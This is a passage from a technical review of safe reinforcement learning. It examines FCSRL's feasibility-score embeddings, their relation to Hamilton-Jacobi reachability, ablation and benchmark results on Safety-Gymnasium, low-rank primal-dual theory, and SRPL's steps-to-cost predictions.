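The target above is a bootstrap estimate, since most of it comes from the network being trained. FCSRL can also run on PPO, which learns only from fresh trajectories of the current policy. In that case Cen and colleagues replace the bootstrap estimate with a Monte Carlo estimate, the maximum over the costs that the agent actually recorded up to the final step $T$:

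$$\bar F_t = \max_{t \le i \le T} \gamma^{\,i-t} c_i$$

The agent can compute these targets in one pass backward from the last step of the trajectory. The cost critic is also switched to Monte Carlo targets, so that both networks learn in the same way.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between one-step bootstrap targets and Monte Carlo targets. A one-step bootstrap target inherits the errors of the current estimate, which are largest early in training, and information about a violation moves back only one step per update. A Monte Carlo target avoids this bias, but it varies more between trajectories and needs a complete trajectory. The stretch of four transitions in FCSRL doesn't remove the first problem, because each of its four targets still bootstraps after one step.

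As a compromise, Chen and colleagues draw a random number of steps and take the maximum of the safety signals recorded over those steps. They also include the network's estimate of the rest, with a probability that shrinks as the number of steps grows. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this method located the boundary between safe and unsafe states more accurately than one-step targets did. The robots followed a fixed policy and had a graded safety signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether an encoder trained on binary costs would also benefit.

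Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a safety critic trained on data from all earlier policies becomes too pessimistic. It can rate a cautious action as dangerous because a reckless early policy took that action and then ran into a hazard. They therefore train their critic on fresh trajectories from the constrained policy. FCSRL's off-policy version draws its transitions from the replay buffer, so its scores are probably somewhat too pessimistic as well. This should do less harm than in a critic that blocks actions, because an embedding trained on exaggerated scores can still separate dangerous states from safe ones.

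### The link to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The idea of scoring a state by a maximum comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system cannot avoid failure. Its value function gives the highest future value of a safety signal, such as how far a robot has intruded into a forbidden area, when the controller keeps that maximum as low as possible. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that the traditional computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and that in practice engineers have applied it to systems with at most six.

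Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted the value function so that an agent can learn it from experience. Their recursion for a fixed policy, with $h(s)$ as the safety signal, is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big(h(s),\ V(s')\big)$$

Replacing $h$ with a binary cost turns this into the recursion for the feasibility score. At a safe step, the terms with $h$ vanish, leaving $\gamma V(s')$. At a violation, the right-hand side is $(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 1$. This is why Cen and colleagues can drop the first term from their target.

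FCSRL gives up much of what reachability analysis normally offers. It averages over the actions of the current policy, whereas reachability analysis assumes the best available action. A position can therefore have a high score because the current policy drives carelessly there, even if a better policy would avoid a violation. FCSRL also imposes no constraint based on the score, so it doesn't guarantee that violations won't happen. In exchange, it needs only a signal that a violation has occurred, not a measure of the distance to one.

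### What the score means as the discount disappears

For a binary cost, the score is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the first violation:

$$F^\pi = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n \Pr(N = n) \ \longrightarrow\ \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \Pr(N = n) = \Pr(\text{a violation occurs}) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1$$

In the limit, one minus the score is therefore the probability that no violation ever occurs, as Cen and colleagues state in their first proposition. Ganai and colleagues describe the undiscounted version as a way to get a meaningful reachability value when the policy or the environment is random. In that setting, a graded cost would give only an expected worst cost, which is of little use for a constraint that must never be broken.

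The score has a probabilistic meaning at smaller values of $\gamma$ too. Chen and colleagues note that $\gamma$ can stand for the probability that an episode continues at each step. Then $\gamma^N$ is the probability that the episode lasts long enough to reach the violation, and the score is the probability that a violation occurs before the episode ends at random. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the random end comes after 100 steps on average.

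Because of the discount, the score depends on both how likely a violation is and how soon it would happen. A state from which a violation is certain in 100 steps scores 0.37, and so does a state with a 37 percent chance of an immediate violation and no danger afterwards. This makes the score more useful for training an encoder than the undiscounted probability. If a policy enters hazards twice per 1,000-step episode on average, at random times, about 86 percent of its episodes contain a violation. Without a discount, nearly every state early in an episode would therefore have a high score, whether the robot was near a hazard or far from one. The discount makes the score rise as the robot approaches a hazard.

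The discount also gives the recursion a single solution. Without it, a score of 1 for every state satisfies $F = \max(c, F')$ even if no violation ever occurs, because each state takes its score from the next. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) analyses the undiscounted recursion for an agent that picks the safest action in a deterministic environment, and shows that it has many solutions. All of them describe regions in which the agent can stay safe forever, except for a spurious one that labels every state unsafe. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a false score of 1 in a safe region shrinks by 1 percent each time the recursion is applied, so it halves after about 69 applications.

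Castellano and colleagues object that discounting makes a safety critic less accurate, and that an approximately safe region doesn't guarantee permanent safety. They train their own critic without a discount and include states known to be safe, which keeps it from converging to the spurious solution. Their objection applies less to FCSRL, which doesn't use its score to certify safety.

### Cost value as the rival target

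The cost value is the obvious alternative to the feasibility score as a prediction target. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an auxiliary objective called value consistency has improved rewards by training the embedding to predict the value function. For comparison, Cen and colleagues built a version for safe reinforcement learning, in which a prediction head estimates the cost value. Everything else matches FCSRL, including the dynamics loss, the target encoder and the bins, so any difference between the two methods comes from the target.

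Along a trajectory, the two targets follow

$$V_t = c_t + \gamma V_{t+1}, \qquad F_t = \max(c_t,\ \gamma F_{t+1})$$

The cost value and the score differ only at violations, where the cost value includes all later costs and the score is 1. In the tasks of Srinivasan and colleagues, every violation ends the episode, so no episode can contain more than one and the two targets are identical. In Safety-Gymnasium, a robot can remain inside a hazard for many steps, so the targets differ.

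Both targets, the score and the cost value, identify the same states as perfectly safe, because each is 0 exactly when no violation can follow. Yang and colleagues make this point for deterministic policies. Similarly, in control, *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an accumulated running cost to recover the set of states that lead to failure, without needing a maximum. The choice between the score and the cost value therefore concerns how to grade the unsafe states.

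The score ignores how long a violation lasts. At the moment the robot enters a hazard, the score is 1 whether it clips the edge for one step or spends 30 steps inside. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the cost value is 1 in the first case and about 26 in the second. Every unsafe step counts toward the cost limit, so the score leaves out relevant information. FCSRL relies on its cost critic, which still learns the cost value, to distinguish the two cases.

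### Is the score really smoother?

Cen and colleagues prefer the score mainly because they consider it smoother and so easier to predict. They measure smoothness as the average absolute change between neighbouring steps, and they claim that on every trajectory this average is no larger for the score than for the cost value.

A small example, not taken from the paper, illustrates the claim. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let an episode run from step 0 to step 7 with violations at steps 5, 6 and 7. The last column is the cost value divided by its peak.

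| Step | Cost | Feasibility score | Cost value | Cost value / 2.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.60 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.98 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.44 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.71 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| End | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total variation of a curve is the sum of its absolute changes. The score rises by 0.41 and then falls by 1, for a total of 1.41. The cost value rises by 1.11 and falls by 2.71, for a total of 3.82. By this measure, the score is much smoother than the cost value.

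The inequality holds for any binary cost and follows from the two recursions. At a step without a violation, the score changes by $(1-\gamma)F_{t+1}$ and the cost value by $(1-\gamma)V_{t+1}$. The score changes by no more than the cost value because a maximum of non-negative terms never exceeds their sum.

At a step with a violation, the score changes by $1 - F_{t+1}$ and the cost value changes by $1 - (1-\gamma)V_{t+1}$. If the next violation comes $k$ steps after step $t+1$, then $F_{t+1} = \gamma^k$. The cost value $V_{t+1}$ is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, which it would reach if every step from that violation onwards were unsafe. Hence $(1-\gamma)V_{t+1} \le F_{t+1}$, so the score again changes by no more than the cost value. If there is no further violation, both changes are 1.

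The printed proof uses a different argument, which contains an error. For a trajectory with a single violation at step $i_0$, it sets the score to 1 at every earlier step and concludes that the score is smoother than the cost value. By definition, the score at an earlier step $t$ is $\gamma^{\,i_0-t}$, which is also the cost value, so neither target is smoother in this case. The proposition still holds, but only as a non-strict inequality.

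Its practical meaning is also doubtful because the measure depends on scale. If each violation cost 0.1 instead of 1, the total variation of the cost value in the example would drop from 3.82 to 0.38, well below the score's 1.41, although the curve would have the same shape. Comparing shapes requires dividing each curve by its peak. The cost value then has a total variation of $3.82/2.71 = 1.41$, the same as the score. The rescaled curves are identical up to step 5. After that, the cost value declines over three steps, while the score stays at 1 and then drops all at once.

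The score can even be rougher than the cost value when each is divided by its peak, because the score returns to its full height at each violation. With one violation at step 0, one at step 5 and no others, the score starts at 1, falls to 0.66, climbs back to 1 and then drops to 0, for a total variation of 1.69. The cost value starts at 1.59 and has a total variation of 2.28, or 1.43 after division by its peak.

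### What remains in the score's favour

The score has the practical advantage of always lying between 0 and 1, whereas the cost value can reach $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that violates on 1 percent of its steps has an average cost value of about 1, so if evenly spaced bins covered the full range, most of them would represent values that seldom occur. A designer can narrow the range, but has to guess in advance how high the early policies' cost values will be.

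At violations, prediction errors also affect the score's targets less than the cost value's. Suppose the head overestimates the next cost value by 5. At a violating step, the target for the current cost value is then too high by 4.95. The corresponding target for the score is exactly 1, as long as the head's prediction for the next step doesn't exceed 1. Each violation therefore stops errors in later predictions from propagating to earlier steps. This may make the learned score less noisy than the learned cost value, even though the true curves are equally smooth after rescaling.

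A plot by Cen and colleagues fits this explanation. They placed the robot at many positions within one region of a PointGoal2 layout and computed both methods' bootstrap targets at each one. The score peaked at the four square obstacles in the region, while the surface of the cost value was more jagged and matched the obstacles less well. They had rescaled the heights, so scale alone doesn't explain the difference. But the plot covers only one region of one layout, and they give no numerical measure of the roughness.

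They also tested the embeddings with a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts a quantity from a fixed embedding. If the prediction is accurate, the embedding contains that quantity in a form that later networks can easily use. They trained a policy with SALE on the vector version of PointGoal2 and recorded 50 trajectories. They embedded the observations from these trajectories with both the FCSRL encoder and the value-consistent model's encoder, and fitted a separate regression for each combination of encoder and target. The table gives the mean squared errors, with the spread over several seeds.

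| Encoder | Error on cost value | Error on feasibility score |
|---|---|---|
| FCSRL | 17.6 ± 5.2 | 0.139 ± 0.047 |
| Value-consistent model | 17.3 ± 4.6 | 0.217 ± 0.096 |

FCSRL's error on the feasibility score is 36 percent lower, but the ranges overlap. The comparison is also biased towards FCSRL, because the probe's targets came from FCSRL's own bootstrap estimates, which are a function of its embeddings. The near tie on the cost value is more informative. Those targets came from the value-consistent model, whose encoder was trained on the cost value, yet that encoder did no better than FCSRL's. This supports the claim that the cost value is a poor training signal for an encoder.

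A linear probe predicts the score poorly from either encoder's embedding. Its mean squared errors of 0.139 and 0.217 are not far below 0.25, the maximum error of a constant guess of 0.5 for any quantity between 0 and 1. A policy with nonlinear layers may extract more information from the same embedding than the linear probe.

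## Does the feasibility score improve policies that read vector states?

A linear probe measures what an embedding contains, but not whether it helps an agent act better. To test that, Cen and colleagues trained agents on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with vector observations: PointGoal1, PointButton1, PointPush1, PointGoal2, CarGoal1 and CarButton1. They trained each agent for 2 million environment steps and ran each setting with five random seeds.

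### Eight kinds of input for the same agents

Cen and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian, which is on-policy (it learns only from fresh data), and TD3-Lagrangian, which is off-policy (it reuses old data), as base algorithms. The cost limit was 10 with TD3 and 25 with PPO, because almost no embedding method earned a positive reward with PPO under a small limit. They set the multiplier $\lambda$ with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing, with weights of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.01. The plain multiplier update uses only the accumulated excess.

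The baselines were the raw observation and six other embeddings: a forward model of raw observations, a latent forward model, an inverse model, temporal contrastive learning, SALE and the value-consistent model. All encoders, transition models and prediction heads had the same size. With FCSRL, SALE and the value-consistent model, the policy and critics received the raw observation along with the embedding, while with the other four methods they received only the embedding. SALE and the value-consistent model are therefore the fairest comparisons for FCSRL.

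TD3-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit on raw observations, while most embeddings helped the final policy end close to it. The embeddings led to about the same cost but different rewards, and FCSRL earned the most reward on most tasks with either base algorithm. Its lead over SALE and the value-consistent model was small on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, where Cen and colleagues suspect that all three were close to the maximum reward. Its lead over the value-consistent model was larger on PointButton1, PointGoal2 and CarButton1, where the agent has to give up more reward to meet the limit.

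Cen and colleagues plot these rewards on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and PPO without a constraint scores 1. Unconstrained PPO is a weak reference on PointPush1, where it earned only 3.1 units of reward. FCSRL with TD3 scores about 3.5 on that task, which they present as a sign of the method's strength. SALE, which has no cost-derived target, also beat PPO there, earning 8.6 units of reward under the same limit as FCSRL.

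### Removing one loss at a time

Cen and colleagues tested which part of FCSRL matters by removing one component at a time from the TD3 version, with a cost limit of 10.

| Variant | PointGoal2 reward | PointButton1 reward | PointGoal2 cost | PointButton1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FCSRL | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | 10.0 ± 7.8 | 9.8 ± 6.0 |
| Without dynamics loss | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 8.5 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
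| Without feasibility loss | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 10.2 ± 5.8 |
| Embedding as sole input | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 7.3 ± 4.3 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 9.6 ± 6.3 |

All the mean costs lie between 9.4 and 10.2, so the rewards are comparable. The deviation of 0.8 in the last row is about a tenth of the others and may be a misprint. Removing the feasibility loss lowers the reward by 44 percent on PointGoal2 and 16 percent on PointButton1. Removing the dynamics loss lowers it by 19 and 2 percent, respectively. On both tasks, the feasibility loss, whose target is derived from costs, contributes more than the purely self-supervised dynamics loss.

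This ranking rests on five seeds, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Cen and colleagues do not define the deviations in this table, but in their plots of the main results they are standard deviations over the five seeds. If the same is true here, the standard error of a difference between two mean rewards is $\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two deviations. For the feasibility loss on PointGoal2, the difference is 5.6 with a standard error of 1.6, which is hard to attribute to chance. For the dynamics loss, it is 2.4 with a standard error of 1.7. On PointButton1, neither loss makes a difference much larger than its standard error.

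The ranking depends on the gap between the two reduced variants, which is 3.2 on PointGoal2 (standard error 1.8) and 1.5 on PointButton1 (standard error 1.7). So the experiment gives good evidence that the feasibility loss helps on PointGoal2, and weaker evidence that it helps more than the dynamics loss.

The ablation may also understate the value of predicting the future. Without the dynamics loss, the feasibility head presumably still scores the embeddings that the transition model predicts, so the head's errors still train the encoder to capture how actions change the danger. The policy and critics also get information about motion from the raw observation, which is how Cen and colleagues explain the small effect of the dynamics loss. An agent without that input might depend more on the dynamics loss.

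Withholding the raw observation causes the largest drop in reward, 54 percent on PointGoal2 and 32 percent on PointButton1. This suggests that the embedding supplements the sensor readings but is a poor replacement for them. Cen and colleagues suspect that the encoder discards information about the reward, such as the distance to the target.

### What a mean cost near the limit says about one policy

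On PointGoal2, the full method has a cost of 10.0 ± 7.8. The average is exactly at the limit, but results vary widely between seeds, so a single trained agent may be far above or below it. For example, five policies with 2, 5, 7, 15 and 21 violations per episode would give this mean and standard deviation. Two of them would exceed the limit, one with more than twice the allowed violations. The policy with 2 violations would be well within the limit but would probably have given up reward to get there.

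The mean is also uncertain. Its standard error is $7.8/\sqrt{5} \approx 3.5$, so the average cost could easily be 7 or 13 with more seeds.

If the deviations also include differences between episodes of the same policy, the result is less worrying. The constraint applies to the average over episodes, so a policy with no violations in most layouts and 30 in a few can still satisfy it.

Some of the spread probably depends on when training stops. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) explain in *SGPC* that the Lagrangian method tends to oscillate around the limit, because the falling multiplier can let a policy that has just met the limit exceed it again. They add that the reward critic can be unreliable just after the policy enters the safe region, because the critic has learned mainly from data outside that region or near its edge. Two runs of the same length can therefore end at different points in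 the oscillation. Cen and colleagues chose the PID controller to steady the cost, but the deviations remain large.

The results therefore support a claim about the average of several training runs. Before using one of the policies, a designer would have to measure that policy's own cost over many episodes.

### Tighter limits and longer predictions

If the feasibility score improves how the agent handles cost, it should matter most when the cost limit is strict. Cen and colleagues tested this on PointPush1 and CarGoal1 with limits of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, again using TD3-Lagrangian. FCSRL outperformed the other embeddings overall. At the loosest limits, it earned about the same reward as SALE and the value-consistent model, and its lead grew as the limit tightened.

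The Lagrangian method may explain this. The policy chooses actions with a high value of $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimates of the reward and cost critics, so an error $e$ in the cost estimate shifts the objective by $\lambda e$. On these two tasks, a policy trained for reward alone already stays within limits of 20 or more, so $\lambda$ can fall to zero, and errors in the cost estimate then stop affecting the policy. Under a strict limit, $\lambda$ has to be larger. Overestimating the cost of a safe passage by 5 violations lowers its apparent value by 0.5 units of reward when $\lambda = 0.1$ and by 5 units when $\lambda = 1$. The larger reduction may be enough to make the robot take a detour.

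Violations also become rarer. On these two tasks, even a policy trained for reward alone produces violations on at most about 2 percent of its steps. At a limit of 5, the share drops to 0.5 percent, which leaves the cost critic fewer fresh examples to learn from. The feasibility head learns from the same few violations, so it can compensate only if its target is easier to learn than the cost value, as Cen and colleagues claim it is.

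FCSRL's extra reward under strict limits probably comes from better handling of cost, not from features that are better for any purpose. Better general features should also raise the reward under loose limits, but FCSRL has no clear lead over SALE there. The sweep covers only two tasks, however.

Cen and colleagues varied the number of predicted steps $K$ on PointPush1 with a cost limit of 10. For $K$ = 2, 4, 6 and 8, FCSRL earned rewards of 9.7, 11.6, 12.4 and 12.6, and SALE earned 7.7, 8.6, 8.6 and 9.1. The reward for temporal contrastive learning rose from 2.2 to 5.1, and the reward for the latent forward model stayed below zero throughout. Mean costs were between 8.4 and 10.7. Most of FCSRL's improvement came by $K = 4$. Similarly, SPR gained little on many Atari games from predicting more than about five steps ahead.

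The deviations of FCSRL's rewards range from 2.5 to 4.3, so the differences between neighbouring values of $K$ mean little. Its lead over SALE is more convincing because it appears at all four lengths, although it is less than two standard errors at each.

### The comparison with other safe algorithms

Cen and colleagues also compared FCSRL with PPO-Lagrangian and three other established algorithms for constrained problems. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) restricts each update to a small change in the policy. FOCOPS, a later method based on CPO, uses simpler, first-order updates. CVPO (constrained variational policy optimisation) finds an improved policy that meets the constraint, then trains the network to match it. The four implementations came from FSRL, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The cost limit was 10 on every task, and each cell shows mean reward / mean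 cost over five seeds.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 | PointPush1 | PointGoal2 | CarGoal1 | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.2 / 10.8 | −0.3 / 12.4 | 0.4 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 23.8 | 7.5 / 14.8 | 0.1 / 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.4 / 10.2 | 1.6 / 9.5 | 2.0 / 9.6 | 3.0 / 22.6 | 14.9 / 26.1 | −0.6 / 19.4 |
| FOCOPS | 10.8 / 12.7 | 6.6 / 42.6 | 0.6 / 10.2 | 6.7 / 73.6 | 15.0 / 36.2 | 0.6 / 17.2 |
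| CVPO | 5.5 / 9.9 | 0.7 / 10.8 | 3.3 / 11.0 | 0.2 / 35.6 | 5.8 / 10.2 | −0.8 / 7.3 |
| FCSRL | 24.4 / 9.3 | 10.5 / 10.1 | 11.8 / 9.7 | 13.5 / 9.7 | 27.6 / 9.9 | 3.6 / 10.4 |

FCSRL has the highest reward on all six tasks. Cen and colleagues count a mean cost of up to 11 as roughly meeting the limit. By that rule, FCSRL meets the limit on all six tasks, CVPO on five, PPO-Lagrangian on three, CPO on two and FOCOPS on one.

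This table is weak evidence about the embedding because FCSRL also changes the base algorithm. It builds on TD3-Lagrangian, which is off-policy, whereas CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are on-policy according to FSRL, and FOCOPS is on-policy according to OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. On-policy algorithms discard each batch of experience soon after using it, so they usually need more environment steps. In the main experiment, the TD3 agents outperformed the PPO agents overall, despite having the stricter limit. CVPO is also off-policy, but it updates its policy differently from TD3.

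The results don't include TD3-Lagrangian on raw observations, but other comparisons indicate how much of FCSRL's lead is unrelated to the feasibility score. On PointPush1, SALE with TD3 earned a reward of 8.6 at a cost of 10.5, a higher reward than any of the four established algorithms. This accounts for over half of the gap between CVPO's 3.3 and FCSRL's 11.8. On PointGoal2, FCSRL without its feasibility loss earned 7.1 at a cost of 9.8, while all four established algorithms earned less and exceeded the cost limit.

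FCSRL's reward on PointGoal2 is 13.5 in the table but 12.7 in the ablation, for what appears to be the same configuration. On PointButton1, its reward in the table is 10.5, the same as that of the ablated version without the dynamics loss. Differences of less than one unit are therefore too small to interpret.

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of FCSRL by October 2026, so the numbers for it come from the group that designed it. Cen and colleagues released code for all six tasks and described their method there as the best model-free one on Safety-Gymnasium as of February 2024. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) discusses FCSRL as related work. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses CVPO and an algorithm with a conservative safety critic as its off-policy baselines, and Liu and colleagues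 use CVPO and Lagrangian versions of TD3 and SAC (soft actor-critic, another off-policy algorithm).

### A 2026 test on an unchanged base algorithm

*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of comparison that the table above lacks. Its agent, REP-PD-NN, trains a network $\phi(s, a)$ that turns an observation and an action into one embedding. The network learns from transitions, without a cost-derived target, and the embedding is fed to the reward and cost critics of a Lagrangian version of SAC. The baseline is trained the same way but uses the raw observation and action. Both agents trained for 1 million steps on three Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds each.

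| Task | Return, raw input | Return, REP-PD-NN | Cost, raw input | Cost, REP-PD-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 ± 0.58 | −0.14 ± 0.03 | 27.85 ± 18.99 | 16.45 ± 12.69 |
| PointPush1 | −1.40 ± 0.60 | −0.17 ± 0.12 | 32.17 ± 14.66 | 12.13 ± 6.95 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 ± 0.71 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | 13.00 ± 8.17 | 10.90 ± 3.85 |

The learned embedding improves both mean return and mean cost on every task. But all the returns are negative, so neither agent learned to do its task. A robot that never moved would do better than both agents on both measures. Its return would be about 0, because it would make no progress in either direction, and it would rarely incur a cost, because nothing in these tasks moves towards it. In Cen and colleagues' experiments, which used the newer version of the suite, the random policy had a return of −0.35 on PointGoal1 and −0.41 on PointPush1. The embedding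 seems to have stopped the agent from driving away from its target, which is very different from helping a competent agent pass safely between hazards.

The differences in cost are also uncertain with only three seeds. On PointPush1, the mean cost falls by 20, about twice its standard error. On the other two tasks, the drop is smaller than its standard error.

The table includes only cases with a gain. Zhou and colleagues call these their "completed positive results", describe the tasks as a subset, and say they excluded failed and preliminary runs. The table therefore cannot show how often a learned embedding fails to help.

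### Why a low-rank environment would need no cost-derived target

The main contribution of Zhou and colleagues is theoretical. They study environments whose transition probabilities have low rank, which means that they factor into two vectors with $d$ entries each:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \phi(s, a)^\top \mu(s')$$

The first vector depends only on the current state and action, and the second only on the next state. Substituting this into the recursion for the cost value $Q_c$ gives

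$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \int P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_c(s')\, ds' = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \phi(s,a)^\top w_c$$

where $V_c(s')$ is the cost value of the next state and $w_c = \int \mu(s') V_c(s')\, ds'$ is a fixed vector for a given policy. Apart from the immediate cost, the cost value is thus a linear function of $\phi$. The same embedding works for the reward value with a different vector in place of $w_c$. It also works for the feasibility score, which at a safe step is $\gamma$ times its expected value at the next step.

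In such an environment, an agent that learned $\phi$ perfectly from transitions alone would have everything it needs to predict future violations, so a cost-derived target would add nothing. In Cen and colleagues' ablation, that target mattered more than the dynamics loss. The two are compatible because their encoder is small, learns from limited data and makes errors, and the choice of target influences where those errors occur.

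For this setting, Zhou and colleagues prove bounds on how much an agent violates its constraint while it learns $\phi$. For the policies that their first algorithm, REP-PD-TEG, outputs, the total violation over $K$ rounds of learning is at most of order $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average violation per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The agent must also try random actions to learn $\phi$. For a policy that includes them, the bound on the total is of order $K^{3/4}$, and halving the per-round bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

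Both bounds let a round that satisfies the constraint with room to spare offset a round that violates it. A second algorithm bounds a stricter total, which adds up only the violations. This bound is again of order $\sqrt{K}$ for the output policies, but it rises to order $K^{7/8}$ when random actions are included. At that rate, halving the bound on the average violation takes 256 times as many rounds. Zhou and colleagues stress that none of these results guarantees safety in each episode during learning.

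The proofs need strong assumptions. The agent chooses from a finite set of candidate models that contains the true one, finds the best fit to its data exactly, and plans exactly in the fitted model. Some policy must satisfy the constraint by a margin. The agent must also be able to sample states that its current policy visits, for example by resetting the environment and running the policy for a random number of steps, and the bounds do not count violations during those runs. The result for the stricter total also requires a clear gap between the planning scores of the actions.

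Zhou and colleagues tried REP-PD-TEG itself only on a toy problem with ten states, where an agent decides when to process a queue of jobs. In a single run, its total constraint violation was far lower than that of an algorithm that learned a similar embedding but ignored the constraint, and comparable to that of a method that received the correct features in advance.

The theorems do not cover REP-PD-NN, the version that Zhou and colleagues tested on the robot tasks. This version replaces the exact fit with small gradient steps on random batches and leaves out the uncertainty bonus that guides exploration in the proofs. The bounds also grow in proportion to the number of possible actions, which is infinite for the Point robot because its motors accept any value within a range.

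## What does an agent gain from predicting the steps left before a violation?

FCSRL trains a network to predict future violations but gives its policy only the embedding. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues give the policy the prediction itself. Their method, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), trains a steps-to-cost model and appends its output, a distribution over the steps left before a violation, to the observation. They designed SRPL for agents that become so cautious after early penalties that they never learn their task.

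### Early penalties in a grid world

Mani and colleagues illustrate the problem with Island Navigation, a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). A robot has to cross an island to reach a goal cell, and it breaks if it enters the water. The original has one map, but Mani and colleagues made four, with different water, starts and goals. They drew one at random for each episode so that the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

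The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the best one. It received an image of the whole grid, a reward at the goal, and a heavy penalty for entering the water, which also ended the episode. It soon gave low estimates to every action on every cell, even far from the water. It then stopped exploring and, since the game has no action for standing still, moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps.

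A second agent also received its Manhattan distance to the nearest water, which is the smallest number of horizontal and vertical moves to a water cell. It learned low estimates for cells at distance 1 and high estimates for cells at distance 3, explored much more of the island and converged to an optimal policy. The image already showed where the water was, but the distance put that information in a form that the network could connect with the penalty after few examples.

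Constrained agents can get stuck in a similar way. When Mani and colleagues lowered CPO's cost limit on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less. At a limit of 0.01, it didn't move. They also tried resetting the DQN during training, a known remedy for agents that overfit to early experience. The resets caused many more failures and didn't significantly improve performance.

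The grid-world experiment shows that a good safety signal helps, but not that an agent can learn one. The original benchmark supplies the distance to water as side information, which most tasks don't provide. That distance is also fixed by the map, whereas a steps-to-cost model learns from the number of steps the agent took before a violation, which depends on how it was behaving.

### Labelling an episode

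At the end of each episode, SRPL labels every state with the number of steps to the next violation, capped at a safety horizon $H_s$ and grouped into bins. The example below uses a horizon of 8 steps and bins of 2, with a single violation at step 9 of a 12-step episode. It follows the pseudocode in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025), which computes the labels in one pass backward from the last step.

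| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to violation, at most 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Bin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The steps-to-cost model is a classifier that ends in a softmax, so it outputs one probability per bin. Its loss for an observation $o$ with the correct bin $y$ is

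$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S2C}} = -\log p_y(o)$$

Suppose the model outputs the probabilities $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$ at step 5. The correct bin is the third, so the loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. As with InfoNCE, a training step raises the score of the correct bin and lowers the others. The score of the fourth bin, which stands for safety, falls the most.

If the agent visits the same state many times, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. For example, if a violation followed within two steps on 3 of 10 visits, and none followed within the horizon on the other 7, the first bin should get 0.3 and the last 0.7.

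For the Safety Gym tasks, Mani and colleagues use a horizon of 80 steps and bins of 4, so the policy receives 20 extra numbers. These distinguish some situations that the feasibility score does not, such as a certain violation in 50 steps and a 61 percent chance of an immediate one. The steps-to-cost model should put all its probability in the thirteenth bin in the first case, and split it between the first and last bins in the second.

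The model is a separate network, so its loss doesn't train the policy's layers. When the observations are camera images, SRPL appends the distribution to the encoder's embedding instead of to the raw observation.

### Fewer violations during training

Mani and colleagues added SRPL to four on-policy algorithms and trained each version with five seeds. The tasks were PointGoal1, PointButton1, pen manipulation and driving in the SafeMetaDrive simulator. Dropping the pen is a failure, and each collision in SafeMetaDrive has a cost. The table gives the results for CPO and for TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method that adjusts its multiplier with a PID controller. Failures, total cost and cost rate cover all of training, while return and success describe the final policy.

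| Measure | CPO | CPO with SRPL | TRPO-PID | TRPO-PID with SRPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4154 ± 1798 | 7176 ± 1392 | 4809 ± 2641 | 5963 ± 1384 |
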